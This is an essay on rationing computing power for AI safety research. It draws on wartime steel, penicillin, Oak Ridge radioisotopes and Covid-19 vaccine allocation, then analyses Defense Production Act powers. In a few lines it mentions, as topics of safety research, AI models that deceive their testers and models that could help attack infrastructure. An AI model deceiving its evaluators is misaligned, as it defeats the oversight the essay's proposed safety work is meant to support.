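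Computing hours are harder to check. A mill's shipping record was decent evidence of where the steel had gone, but a delivery record for an accelerator shows only who has it, not what it is used for. The office would therefore need records of use by workload, which Anthropic, for one, does not keep. A company that receives 7,000 chips for safety work could also move 7,000 of its own from safety to product development and still file accurate reports. The wartime Board had a mild version of this problem with contractors who had other sources of metal.

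Differences in quality would complicate the rationing of accelerators less than they complicated the rationing of metals. The Controlled Materials Plan dealt with 13 categories of carbon steel, ten of alloy steel and 21 classes of aluminium shapes and alloys, and one shipyard needed 763 kinds of steel plate every month. Accelerators come in far fewer types. But H100-equivalents, like tons, are too crude a unit for the final allotment. Seven thousand older chips spread over ten sites could test finished models perfectly well but would be poorly suited to one large training run, which requires fast connections between chips. The office would have to specify the type of chip and how the chips are connected, much as the Board told mills which shapes to roll.

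The most serious doubt is whether accelerators are the right thing to ration. The Board controlled steel, but shortages of valves and motors held up the ships while steel sat unused in the shipyards. In 2026 memory limits how many accelerators manufacturers can make, packaging may limit them too, and finished chips can't run without electricity. Rationing accelerators can change who gets them but can't increase the supply, and an allotment to a claimant without a powered site would be wasted. At a minimum, the office would have to ask about power before it allotted chips, and it might do better to allot capacity in data centres that are already running.

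Much of the supply chain also lies outside any one government's jurisdiction. The War Production Board could send monthly production directives to American steel mills, but an American office could not give such orders to Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea. Copper is a closer parallel than steel because the United States depended on foreign copper during the Korean War. Dorn lists the planners' failure to secure a strong international control system among the reasons they struggled to get enough.

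Allocating AI compute would be easier in one respect than allocating materials was in 1942. The Production Requirements Plan failed because it had to process reports from 30,000 plants, many of which did not know where their products went. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and they know how many chips they have and roughly where they are. An office could therefore use the method that failed for steel and ask each large owner directly for its stocks, orders and spare power, while letting small safety groups certify their own needs.

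## How civilian agencies shared out scarce goods for medicine and research

American officials shared out penicillin from 1943, radioisotopes from 1946, and Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021. The agencies that shared out steel in 1943 could say how many ships or tanks it would become, but doctors and biologists could not promise results in this way. Safety researchers who ask for chips are in much the same position.

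### Penicillin

Penicillin comes from a mould that manufacturers at first grew in small flasks. American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*. Output in May 1943 must therefore have been about 400 million units. A severe case of blood poisoning took roughly a million units to treat, so that month's production would have treated about 400 such patients in the whole country, including soldiers.

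Doctors decided from the start which civilians got penicillin. Until mid-1943, the chemotherapy committee of the National Research Council, a scientific body that advised the government, supplied the drug to only 22 specialists. Chester Keefer, a professor of medicine in Boston, led the committee. The specialists could use penicillin against staphylococcal infections and a few others that sulfa drugs, the best earlier treatment, had failed to cure, according to *Penicillin and the American Public*, an online teaching archive. In July 1943 the War Production Board took control of all penicillin output, using the power over scarce materials that Congress had granted in the Second War Powers Act of 1942. The board divided the drug among the Army, the Navy, the Public Health Service and research, and left Keefer's committee to decide which civilians got any.

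Keefer released penicillin only where other treatments had failed, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Infections that interested the military had priority. If a family wrote to him, the patient's doctor still had to send a full dossier. He also collected detailed reports on the patients who received the drug, so treating civilians added to what the armed forces knew about it.

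The best-known patient Keefer refused was Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago who had written to Eleanor Roosevelt. Her infection had reached her heart, and doctors believed penicillin could not save her, according to Time's *Rush on Penicillin* (1943). She died. There seems to have been no formal way to appeal, and informal appeals had uneven results. That same summer a father had telephoned a New York newspaper about his baby daughter, who was dying of a staphylococcal infection. The city editor persuaded an official of the War Production Board to release some penicillin, and four hours later one of the newspaper's cars delivered it with a police escort. Penicillin worked well on such infections, so Keefer's committee might have approved her treatment anyway. But readers had learned whom to call, and requests poured into the Board, the Army and the White House.

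The size of the penicillin supply was a military secret, and A. N. Richards, who chaired the government's Committee on Medical Research, thought it cruel to raise hopes that he could not meet. The Office of War Information disagreed, arguing that informed citizens would support the war more willingly. Keefer complained that reporters misrepresented his committee's policy, but officials released so little information that reporters could hardly have got it right. The number of civilians treated is uncertain. *Time* reported several hundred by August 1943, while *Penicillin and the American Public* describes the 500 patients treated by then as almost entirely soldiers.

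One of the most valuable discoveries of the period came from a researcher who used part of his allotment for a different disease. John Mahoney, who ran a Public Health Service laboratory on Staten Island, received penicillin for work on gonorrhoea in men. Parascandola's *John Mahoney and the Introduction of Penicillin to Treat Syphilis* recounts that he diverted a little of it to syphilis, though other accounts trace his first supply elsewhere. The drug did nothing to the bacteria in a test tube, and a cautious committee might have stopped there, but it worked in rabbits. The government programme then gave him more, and in June 1943 he began treating four patients with 1.2 million units each. The total, 4.8 million units, was about 0.02% of American output for the year. By 1944 penicillin was the main treatment for syphilis in the American and British forces.

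The decision on Barker also looks different in hindsight, because in May 1944 Time's *20th Century Seer* listed bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart, among the diseases against which penicillin was effective but not fully tested. Nobody knows whether the drug would have saved her, and Keefer had to decide on the evidence of 1943. But an office that favours uses already supported by evidence will leave other uses untested unless it reserves a little of the supply for them.

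Growing output soon made case-by-case decisions unnecessary. In May 1944 the Board let about 1,000 hospitals buy monthly quotas of penicillin for their own patients and for other hospitals, and by mid-June it had added another 1,000. In one area the supply went to the three hospitals that treated the most patients, according to a newsletter of the time quoted by Kaiser Permanente (2014). Local doctors now chose the patients, with advice from Keefer's *Penicillin, indications, contra-indications, mode of administration and dosage for penicillin* (1944), a four-page leaflet from the Board's Civilian Penicillin Distribution Unit.

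Supply did not meet all needs by June 1944, as officials had predicted in January that it would, because doctors found new uses for penicillin faster than factories could add output. The Board released the drug for ordinary sale on 15 March 1945. American plants made more than 6.8 trillion units that year, up from 21 billion in 1943. Besides rationing penicillin, the Board had contributed to this growth by picking 21 manufacturers from more than 175 candidates and giving them top priority for construction materials. Without the new factories, Keefer's committee would have had to keep choosing patients one by one well beyond May 1944.

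He later did the same job for streptomycin, another early antibiotic. The stated aim was to find out how well it worked and how toxic it was. According to Time's *Report on Streptomycin*, the people who pressed him for the drug included congressmen asking on behalf of their constituents.

### Radioisotopes from Oak Ridge

A radioisotope is an unstable form of an element, and its radiation lets researchers follow it through a plant, an animal or a patient. Biochemists had used small amounts since the 1930s. The reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the Manhattan Project had built in 1943 as a pilot plant for making plutonium, could produce far more. Scientists on the project proposed opening this supply to civilians, and the first shipment went to a cancer hospital in St Louis in August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over at the start of 1947. By 1955 it had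 sent out nearly 64,000 shipments, or around 7,000 a year, according to *Life Atomic*, a history of the programme (Creager, 2013).

Keefer's committee had worked out its own order of priority for penicillin, but Congress wrote one for radioactive by-products into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act authorised the Commission to distribute them, with or without charge, and required it to prefer applicants who wanted them for research or medical treatment. The Commission had to refuse material to anyone who was not equipped to handle it safely, and recall it from anyone who broke the safety rules.

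Applicants described the proposed work, their equipment and their experience with radioactivity. The Commission's staff examined the applications with advice from committees of outside scientists and doctors, especially on uses in human patients. The reviewers mainly asked whether an applicant could do the work competently and safely. From 1948, applicants who lacked experience could take short courses in handling isotopes at Oak Ridge.

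The reviewers seldom had to decide whose project mattered most, because the Atomic Energy Commission could usually supply them all. The projects had little in common. One Commission report has sections on the movement of minerals in plants, tracer research on trees, crop pests and photosynthesis. No panel could have ranked a study of crop pests against a treatment for thyroid disease on a single scale.

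The Atomic Energy Commission was also open about where the isotopes went. Another of its reports to Congress lists the users by state, institution and department, and includes a bibliography of work on the uses of isotopes. This was better practice than is common today. *How Should Critical Medications Be Rationed During Shortages?* (Fox and Wynia, 2024) points out that hospitals facing drug shortages rarely have clear criteria for rationing a particular medicine, or a clear statement of who applies them.

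The Commission was generous with isotopes partly because it wanted the public to stop associating atomic energy only with war, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. It set up a chemical plant beside the reactor to purify isotopes for laboratories. It could also supply hospitals with almost no loss to the weapons programme, because larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for bombs. An office that wanted accelerators from a defence ministry's order could not expect such easy terms, because the ministry would have to give up part of its own supply.

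Foreigners had to wait longer than Americans for isotopes. The Commission announced its first shipment abroad only in September 1947, after a debate about whether withholding isotopes would protect the American lead in nuclear technology. Creager (2009) argues that withholding them no longer served its purpose, partly because the British and Canadian governments began selling isotopes to foreign buyers with fewer restrictions.

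The scheme ended gradually. As isotopes became plentiful, the review of applicants turned into ordinary licensing of people who handle radioactive material. Private companies took over most of the processing and sale, and over time the Commission stopped supplying products that industry could provide.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, was a joint programme of the US health and defence departments to get Covid-19 vaccines developed and made quickly. The government put priority ratings under the Defense Production Act on vaccine makers' orders for equipment, materials and factory time. Once doses were available, health officials shared them among the states.

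By December 2020, officials had put ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, according to a GAO report from early 2021. The ratings did not end all shortages. Staff at one vaccine factory told GAO they were waiting four to twelve weeks for items that normally shipped within a week before the pandemic.

Rated orders also delayed unrated ones. In December 2020, the drug company Horizon Therapeutics announced that it would run short of Tepezza, its treatment for an eye disease that can threaten sight. Catalent, the contractor that filled its vials, had to give the production time to rated vaccine orders, and supply did not resume until the following spring. With about 3,000 Americans a day dying of Covid-19 in January 2021, the delay was probably worth accepting. But the affected patients had no chance to make their case, because a supplier must put rated orders first, whatever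 the other orders are for.

In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Joe Biden to release raw materials that its factories needed. In June the US government lifted the priority ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, which it had not authorised for use at home, so that suppliers could again decide whose orders to fill first.

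Health officials had an easier legal position because the federal government had bought the vaccine doses and could attach conditions to them. They divided each week's supply among the states in proportion to adult population. An outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, recommended vaccinating health workers and residents of care homes first, followed by people over 75 and front-line workers. The states made the final decisions, and their choices varied widely, which is the starting point of a discussion among doctors and ethicists published by ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health emergencies.

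Dividing doses by population had an advantage over the wartime handling of metals, because a state could not get more by exaggerating its needs. However, the formula did not account for how fast a state could use its doses. By mid-January 2021, vaccinators had given fewer than half of the doses delivered. People outside the current priority group had nobody to appeal to and had to wait, but every state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021, four months after the first authorisation. The federal government bought the vaccines until autumn 2023, when they moved to ordinary commercial sale.

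### Need, knowledge and ownership

| | Penicillin, 1943–45 | Radioisotopes, from 1946 | Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply controlled by | War Production Board; companies made and sold the drug | Manhattan Project, then the Atomic Energy Commission, as owner of the reactor | Federal government, as buyer of the doses |
| Shared out by | Keefer's committee, then hospitals | Commission staff, with expert committees | Federal officials among states, then states among people |
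| Criterion | Other treatments had failed and penicillin was likely to work; later, hospital quotas | Competence and safety, with preference for research and medicine | Population for states; exposure and risk of death for people |
| Appeal | No formal route known; pleas to officials, newspapers and the White House | No separate route known; training for the inexperienced | No individual hearing |
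| Exit | Ordinary sale from 15 March 1945 | Gradual move to licences and private suppliers | All adults eligible by April 2021; commercial sale from 2023 |

Whether a scarce medicine should go first to research or to the patients in greatest need depended mostly on how much was already known about it. In early 1943 doctors did not know the right doses of penicillin or the full range of infections it could cure, and what they learned from the few patients treated then improved the treatment of everyone who came later. By December 2020 large trials had shown that the first Covid vaccines worked, so officials could give the first doses to the people at greatest risk.

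Safety work includes both urgent and longer-term claims on computing. A model that its developer will release in three weeks needs testing before then, whereas a study of why some training methods produce deceptive models can wait a month and might help with every later model. If both are in one queue, the urgent tests will tend to go first each time. An office could avoid this by giving each kind of work a fixed share and, with Mahoney in mind, letting researchers use a few per cent of their computing hours on anything they like.

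The three schemes also divided the work differently between experts and officials. The War Production Board decided how much penicillin to leave for research and civilians, and doctors decided who got it. For vaccines, experts recommended an order of priority and elected governments could change it, which seems right for questions such as whether a teacher should come before a pensioner. MEHP Online's *Resource Allocation Lessons from COVID-19* describes a general framework for allocating scarce medical resources, which the bioethicists Ezekiel Emanuel and Govind Persad built from the guidance of American, British and international bodies. Such principles can help an office set its shares, but someone with technical knowledge still has to judge individual projects.

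Those experts will often have a stake in the result. Time reported that Keefer treated victims of a Boston nightclub fire with penicillin, so he used the drug he rationed. His stake probably did little harm, because he had no product to sell. The problem is worse for AI, because many of the people best able to judge a safety project work, or hope to work, for the companies that would be asking for chips. Publishing the full list of recipients, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, would at least let outsiders look for favouritism.

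Ownership also mattered. Because the Commission owned its material, it could set conditions and recall the material without overruling a private supplier. The federal government could send vaccines to the states because it had paid for them. The War Production Board did not own the penicillin it controlled, so it needed wartime powers. An office with its own cluster would be in the Commission's position, while one that relied on companies' chips would be in the Board's and would know far less than the companies about how they used the chips.

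But an owner's interests may influence who gets the supply. The Commission promoted atomic energy while judging who could handle its products safely, and an agency that ran a national AI cluster might similarly favour projects that made the cluster look useful. As Operation Warp Speed suggests, one body could secure the supply while another decides who uses it.

### Whether safety research is too different

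One objection to comparing computing for safety research with penicillin and vaccines is that the medicines came in standard doses and had measurable benefits. A doctor could often see within days whether penicillin was working, but safety research produces arguments, test results and sometimes a method that proves useful years later.

The first half of this objection is weak, because computing hours are also fairly uniform, at least on chips of the same type with similar connections, and isotopes were shared out despite being much less uniform than penicillin. Predicting the benefits is harder. Isotopes are the best precedent for this problem, because the Commission supplied them to thousands of studies whose value nobody could have predicted. It set a minimum standard of competence and safety and mostly left applicants to judge the merits of their own studies.

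This works only while there is nearly enough for everyone who meets the minimum standard. Suppose an office has 15 million chip-hours for a quarter, and 60 competent groups each ask for 500,000. The requests total 30 million, so the office has to refuse half of that, and the standard doesn't help it choose among the groups. Halving every request would be a poor solution. The first patient at Oxford to receive penicillin, a policeman, improved remarkably within days, then died when the supply ran out. A retraining study that stops halfway may be as useless as that unfinished treatment, and the hours it used would have completed another group's study.

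The office would then have to fund some projects in full and reject others, choosing by expert judgement, by lot or by a mixture of the two. Demanding results from everyone it supplied, as Keefer did, would help it improve over time, especially if it also required reports on failed experiments. It would learn much more slowly than he did, though, and companies could quite easily describe work on their next product as safety research. Keefer rarely faced that problem, because a doctor could not easily pass off a broken leg as blood poisoning.

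## What the law lets a civilian office do with chips and data centres

An office that owns its computers can share out time on them as it sees fit. To use part of a company's computing, it needs the company's agreement or a legal power to compel it. In the United States, most such powers come from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The Act gives its powers to the President, who delegates most of them to departments through Executive Order 13603 of 2012.

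Three parts of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I lets the government require companies to fill certain orders first, and lets it allocate goods. Title III lets it pay for new supply, and Title VII contains the definitions and a power to demand information. These powers are probably broad enough for a civilian department to get computing for safety work ahead of commercial customers. The department could not do this alone, because other departments, including the Pentagon, control several of the steps. Most of the Act also expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

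### Priority and allocation

Section 101 of the Act lets the President use both methods the War Production Board tried. The President can make a company accept a contract and perform it before its other work, if the President considers the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose.

The President must make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and there must be no other way to meet defence needs without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause "appreciable hardship". *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes these findings and presents them as a condition on Title I as a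 whole, but section 101 attaches them only to control of general distribution, and the executive order follows that narrower wording. A single order for one cluster of accelerators would therefore not need the findings, but a plan to allot the whole supply would.

An office could easily show that accelerators are scarce, because memory makers are sold out into 2027. It might have more trouble showing hardship, because safety work needs so few accelerators. A government with enough money could probably buy the 8,000 in the earlier example, out of a supply of 100,000, without causing other customers appreciable hardship. A finding of hardship becomes plausible only if the office counts safety work together with the 130,000 accelerators that defence and other rated customers want.

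The Commerce Department's rules for industrial goods, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), allow three types of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. A directive makes it take, or refrain from, a particular action. An allotment caps the quantity someone may use for a given purpose, so it would not guarantee a safety group any chips. To guarantee a supply, the office would need a set-aside, followed by rated orders that use the reserved capacity.

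American officials have seldom used allocation since the Korean War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it in April 2020 to keep masks, gloves and respirators from leaving the country. An allotment plan for accelerators would be far larger than anything today's officials have run.

### One order from approval to delivery

Suppose CAISI wants 512 accelerators, the top of the range in the Federation of American Scientists memo. Being part of Commerce, which runs DPAS, does not entitle CAISI to a priority rating. Commerce can use the system only for approved programmes, and a new programme needs a written determination that it is necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The executive order makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for military programmes, the Secretary of Energy for energy programmes and the Secretary of Homeland Security for nearly everything else,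 so CAISI would most likely have to persuade Homeland Security.

An agency then has to place the order. Commerce has delegated the power to rate orders to Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. One of these delegate agencies could sponsor CAISI's purchase.

The order carries the letters DO or DX and a symbol for the programme, such as A1 for aircraft. A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Only the Secretary of Defense (whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War) or the deputy secretary can approve a programme for DX. The order must also have a signature, a standard statement that the supplier has to follow the DPAS rules, and a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count).

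A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. It must accept an order for something it normally sells, and it may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may also refuse a customer who will not or cannot meet its usual payment terms.

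A rating therefore gives an order priority but, like an allotment, does not pay for the chips. At the earlier price of $40,000 each, CAISI would need about $20 million, and without a separate appropriation the supplier could lawfully refuse the order.

Once the supplier accepts the order, it rearranges its schedule as needed to fill it. If two DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier required delivery date goes first, so CAISI's order for a cluster would compete on equal terms with a DO order for radar parts. The supplier must also put the same rating on its own purchases for the order, except for small ones that would arrive in time without it, so the rating passes from the server maker to the makers of power supplies and cables. If an order is held up, the buyer can ask Commerce for special priorities assistance, and Commerce can issue a directive to resolve the problem.

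Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is too small to deter a chip company, but the threat of prison might deter its executives. The Act also protects companies from damages if obeying it makes them break other contracts. A federal appeals court read this protection broadly in 1976, after Eastern Air Lines sued the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas over airliners that military work had delayed. A cloud customer who lost chips to a rated safety order would probably have no claim against the supplier.

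Civilian departments have used Title I of the Defense Production Act outside wartime. In January 2001 the Energy Department used it, along with a law on gas emergencies, to keep natural gas flowing to a Californian utility. Suppliers had been cutting the utility off because they doubted it could pay. The case supports a civilian role, but AI, unlike energy, has no clause of its own in section 101 and no department of its own to make the findings.

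| Decision | Who makes it now | Could Commerce act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new programme | Defense, Energy or Homeland Security | No |
| Rate an order in an approved programme | Commerce or a delegate agency | Yes |
| Approve a programme for DX | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | No |
| Control the general distribution of chips | Commerce, with the President's approval | No |
| Approve purchases and subsidies under section 303 | The President in person, who may waive the requirement in some cases | No |
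| Survey companies about chips and capacity | Commerce, among others | Yes |

Congress created a Defense Production Act Committee in 2009 to coordinate the departments and advise the President. According to the Congressional Research Service, no President ever appointed the executive director the law called for, and Congress later removed the post and reduced the committee's job mainly to reporting on Title I. FEMA coordinates the Act's programmes across the government. Schadlow, in a Hudson Institute paper on reforming the Act, calls FEMA's role increasingly misplaced and describes contracting offices across the agencies as few, scattered and short of expertise. FEMA has acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage the Act during the pandemic. An office for safety computing would need its own specialists, since nobody in this system seems to have the job of judging a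 request for chip-hours.

### New chips, cloud time, buildings and Taiwan

New chips are the easiest case. Nvidia is an American company that sells accelerators, so it would have to accept a rated order for them. An order for 512 would barely affect its other customers. It would take priority over the private contracts that reserve future supply for large buyers, because those contracts have no rating.

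Rated orders are more awkward to use for rented cloud time. DPAS covers services, so a cloud company that sells time on accelerators would have to accept a rated order for it, but the rating does not determine whose jobs the company interrupts. The company might interrupt its least profitable customers, some of which could be university groups doing their own safety work. An office could reduce this risk by ordering well ahead and accepting hours at night or between large jobs.

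The office would have more trouble getting computing time from a developer that keeps all its chips for its own use. Under DPAS, a supplier may refuse a rated order for something that it makes or acquires only for its own use and has not sold in the previous two years. Google sells time on its chips, but a company that doesn't could use this exception. If the company refused, the office would need an allocation order, which is a much bigger political step.

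Suppliers may refuse rated orders under the Defense Production Act for services they do not offer. An agency could probably place a rated order for ordinary paid use of a released model, but it would find it much harder to get an unreleased model or a copy of its weights. Outside testers often lack that access more than they lack chips. The Pentagon has threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but no court seems to have settled how far Title I can force a company to supply something it has chosen not to sell.

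A whole data centre involves several departments. Commerce can rate orders for servers, transformers and cooling equipment, although its rules restrict using ratings to expand a plant unless an agency specifically authorises it. The Energy Department is responsible for electricity. Neither department can use a rating to obtain a state permit or shorten the time engineers need to build a grid connection.

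The Act does not let the government take over an existing data centre. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Commerce could still try to allocate the use of "facilities", a term that covers buildings and related services. For instance, it might order a data centre's owner to set aside 5% of its capacity for rated safety work. Such an order would go well beyond recent practice, and the owner would probably challenge it in court.

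Most advanced accelerators come from the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's best chips. An American priority rating has no legal force there, so it could not require TSMC to make more chips. Nvidia would still have to give rated customers first claim on the chips it received, wherever they were made.

Agreements between governments help a little. The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with several allies, including South Korea since 2023, under which each side helps the other get defence orders filled early. These arrangements rely heavily on voluntary promises by companies, and a civilian safety programme would have to get the Pentagon to ask on its behalf. A rating can also apply to TSMC's plant in Arizona, but when the plant produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

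These limits matter much less to a small safety programme than to a government that wants more chips in total. A testing institute with 512 accelerators on order needs an earlier place in Nvidia's queue, which it can get under American law.

### Money under Title III

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government increase supply through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Section 303 covers purchases of industrial resources and critical technology "for Government use or resale". An office could use this wording to buy accelerators for its own cluster, and perhaps to sell time on them. In a September 2024 paper in Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, Joel Dodge sets out how the executive branch could use the Act to acquire semiconductors and other hardware for a public cloud.

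Before such a purchase, the President must determine that the item is essential to the national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the purchase is the most practical and cost-effective remedy. Ordinary accelerators are a poor fit for the second condition, because the largest cloud companies already spend heavily on data centres. A small data centre hardened against foreign intelligence services would be a better candidate, because few commercial customers would pay for one.

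A determination under section 303 needs little detail, as the Trump administration's use of the section for oil in October 2026 shows. On 8 October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money for refineries, storage and fuel logistics. On 22 October the President signed a memorandum finding petroleum capacity essential to the national defense. It cited limited finance, long lead times, permits, infrastructure bottlenecks and supply chains, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A lawyer could cite most of the same reasons for a secure data centre.

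The President's October memorandum to the Secretary of War named no projects or amounts, and it waived the separate written determination and notice to Congress that each action normally requires, according to National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA*. The President had issued an identically worded finding to the Secretary of Energy in April, so two departments now have the same authority. A civilian department can evidently run a Title III programme, but the President can give the same job to the Pentagon by issuing another finding.

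Money may not produce much extra fuel soon. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, Tom Kloza, an adviser to the fuel company Gulf Oil, said that American refineries had no spare capacity and that bringing units back online takes months. The supply of memory chips is similarly limited, because existing factories are committed and new ones are years away. Title III could help fund a plant that opens in 2030, but it would do little for a safety team that needs chips next spring.

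Section 303 actions that total more than $50 million for one shortfall require an Act of Congress. That amount would buy only 1,250 accelerators at $40,000 each. But the President can waive the requirement in a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Presidents have done so fairly regularly.

The money passes through the Defense Production Act Fund, which the Secretary of Defense manages. The Secretary is responsible for the accounts but does not necessarily decide how other departments spend their share. The Pentagon is the Fund's main user. It requested about $30.4 billion for activities under the Act in fiscal year 2027, mainly for areas such as chemicals, minerals and munitions. A safety programme that received 0.1% of that would have about $30 million, enough for about 760 accelerators.

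Title III assistance can go only to businesses in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or Britain, so a new memory-chip line in South Korea would not qualify. The government has also used section 303 to buy shares, although the section does not explicitly mention share purchases. MP Materials, a rare-earths company, announced in July 2025 that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. A government that owned shares in a data-centre company could press it to reserve some capacity for safety work.

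### Information under Title VII

An office has to know where chips are before it can allocate them. Section 705 of the Act, in Title VII, lets the President require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from anyone, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce already runs such studies, and in early 2024, for example, it began asking companies about their use of older types of chips.

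President Biden applied this power to AI in an executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also covered owners of clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100 chips at their peak in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 100,000 in 16-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished its reporting rule.

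An office could use the same authority to make the largest owners of accelerators report their stocks, their spare power and the hours each kind of work used every quarter. Companies that don't track those hours would object to the cost, but section 705 covers record-keeping, so an office could require them to start.

Companies could expect some protection, because the Act keeps most of this information confidential. The office would have to publish totals and withhold what each company reported. Outsiders would still learn more than they know now about how much computing power goes to safety work, though not as much as they would like.

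Surveys are the easiest part of the Act for a civilian office within Commerce to use, because they don't involve taking chips from anyone and Commerce already has staff who know how to run them.

### Whether safety work is "national defense"

Every compulsory power in the Act depends on its definition of "national defense". The definition, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" and any directly related activity. It does not mention AI. The argument that the definition includes safety work has four premises.

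It starts from the claim that some AI models can help people attack things the definition protects, such as power grids, hospitals and water systems, or help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers already do much of their testing on the assumption that this is possible.

The argument also depends on safety work reducing the danger. Testing a model for cyber-attack skills plausibly does, because a developer that learns its model has them can add safeguards or delay the release. It is less clear that studying why small models deceive their testers does, because any better safeguards might come years later or not at all.

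The work must also count as protection or as directly related to it, not merely as useful background. Lawyers could dispute which work qualifies, but if "directly related" covers every study that might someday make infrastructure safer, the phrase excludes almost nothing.

Finally, the President or a delegate must judge that giving this work priority is necessary or appropriate. The law leaves that judgement largely to the executive, so a court would probably be reluctant to overrule it if the order were modest.

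| Safety work | Closest part of the definition | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model's ability to attack power or water systems | Critical infrastructure protection | Well |
| Tests of help with biological weapons | Homeland security | Well, if the concern is terrorism |
| Protection of model weights from foreign theft | Directly related activity | Fairly well, especially for models that the military uses |
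| Monitoring of a company's AI agents | Critical infrastructure protection | Depends on what the agents can reach |
| General research on deceptive models | Directly related activity | Weakly |

Past practice favours a broad reading of "national defense" in the Defense Production Act. Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber 2026), a short essay by a law professor, gives the example of renewable energy, which the Act's declaration of policy encourages. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argued in a 2021 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that the government could use an updated Act to encourage the development and governance of AI.

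Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to the breadth of this definition. He argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Recent history partly supports him, since Biden used the Act for clean energy and Trump used it for oil. But he is arguing about what the law should allow. If the definition already covers solar panels and oil storage, it is hard to see why it would exclude testing whether an AI model can black out a city.

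Another objection is that AI safety lacks an agreed definition. National Taxpayers Union criticised Biden's order in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, calling it a stretch to use the Act for "safe, reliable, and effective" AI when neither industry nor Congress had agreed on what those words meant. The group also doubted that AI posed such dangers, and pointed to an unclaimed prize for a model that could match a gold medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in 2025, which weakens the doubt about capability. The lack of a definition is still a good objection, because an office with a vague definition could give ratings to almost any AI project.

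Critics could also cite H.R. 7688, the main bill to renew the Act, which would add public health emergencies to the definition. The bill mentions AI only as one of several technologies for a new subcommittee to study. A court might infer that Congress adds a subject to the definition when it wants that subject covered.

The size of an order would probably matter too. The Supreme Court has held since 2022 that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A rated order for 512 chips falls far short of that. An order diverting a tenth of the country's accelerators to safety research might well qualify, and the government would then want clearer statutory language than "any directly related activity".

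Tests for cyber and biological misuse seem to qualify under current law. General alignment research could qualify if a President said it did, but the next President could easily cancel such a programme, as Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, usually routinely, but recent extensions have been short. The powers lapsed from October 2025 until November, when a new law extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defence law then moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the briefing's 2026 update.

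Congress avoided a second lapse that September by extending the Act in a stopgap spending law, which moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the President signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The October memorandum on oil therefore relied on an Act that was due to expire in seven weeks.

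Another stopgap spending bill looked inevitable when Congress returned on 30 November, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The White House had suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats wanted to block money for the war with Iran. To extend the Act as well, Congress would again have to include a clause for it in the spending bill, or pass a separate law.

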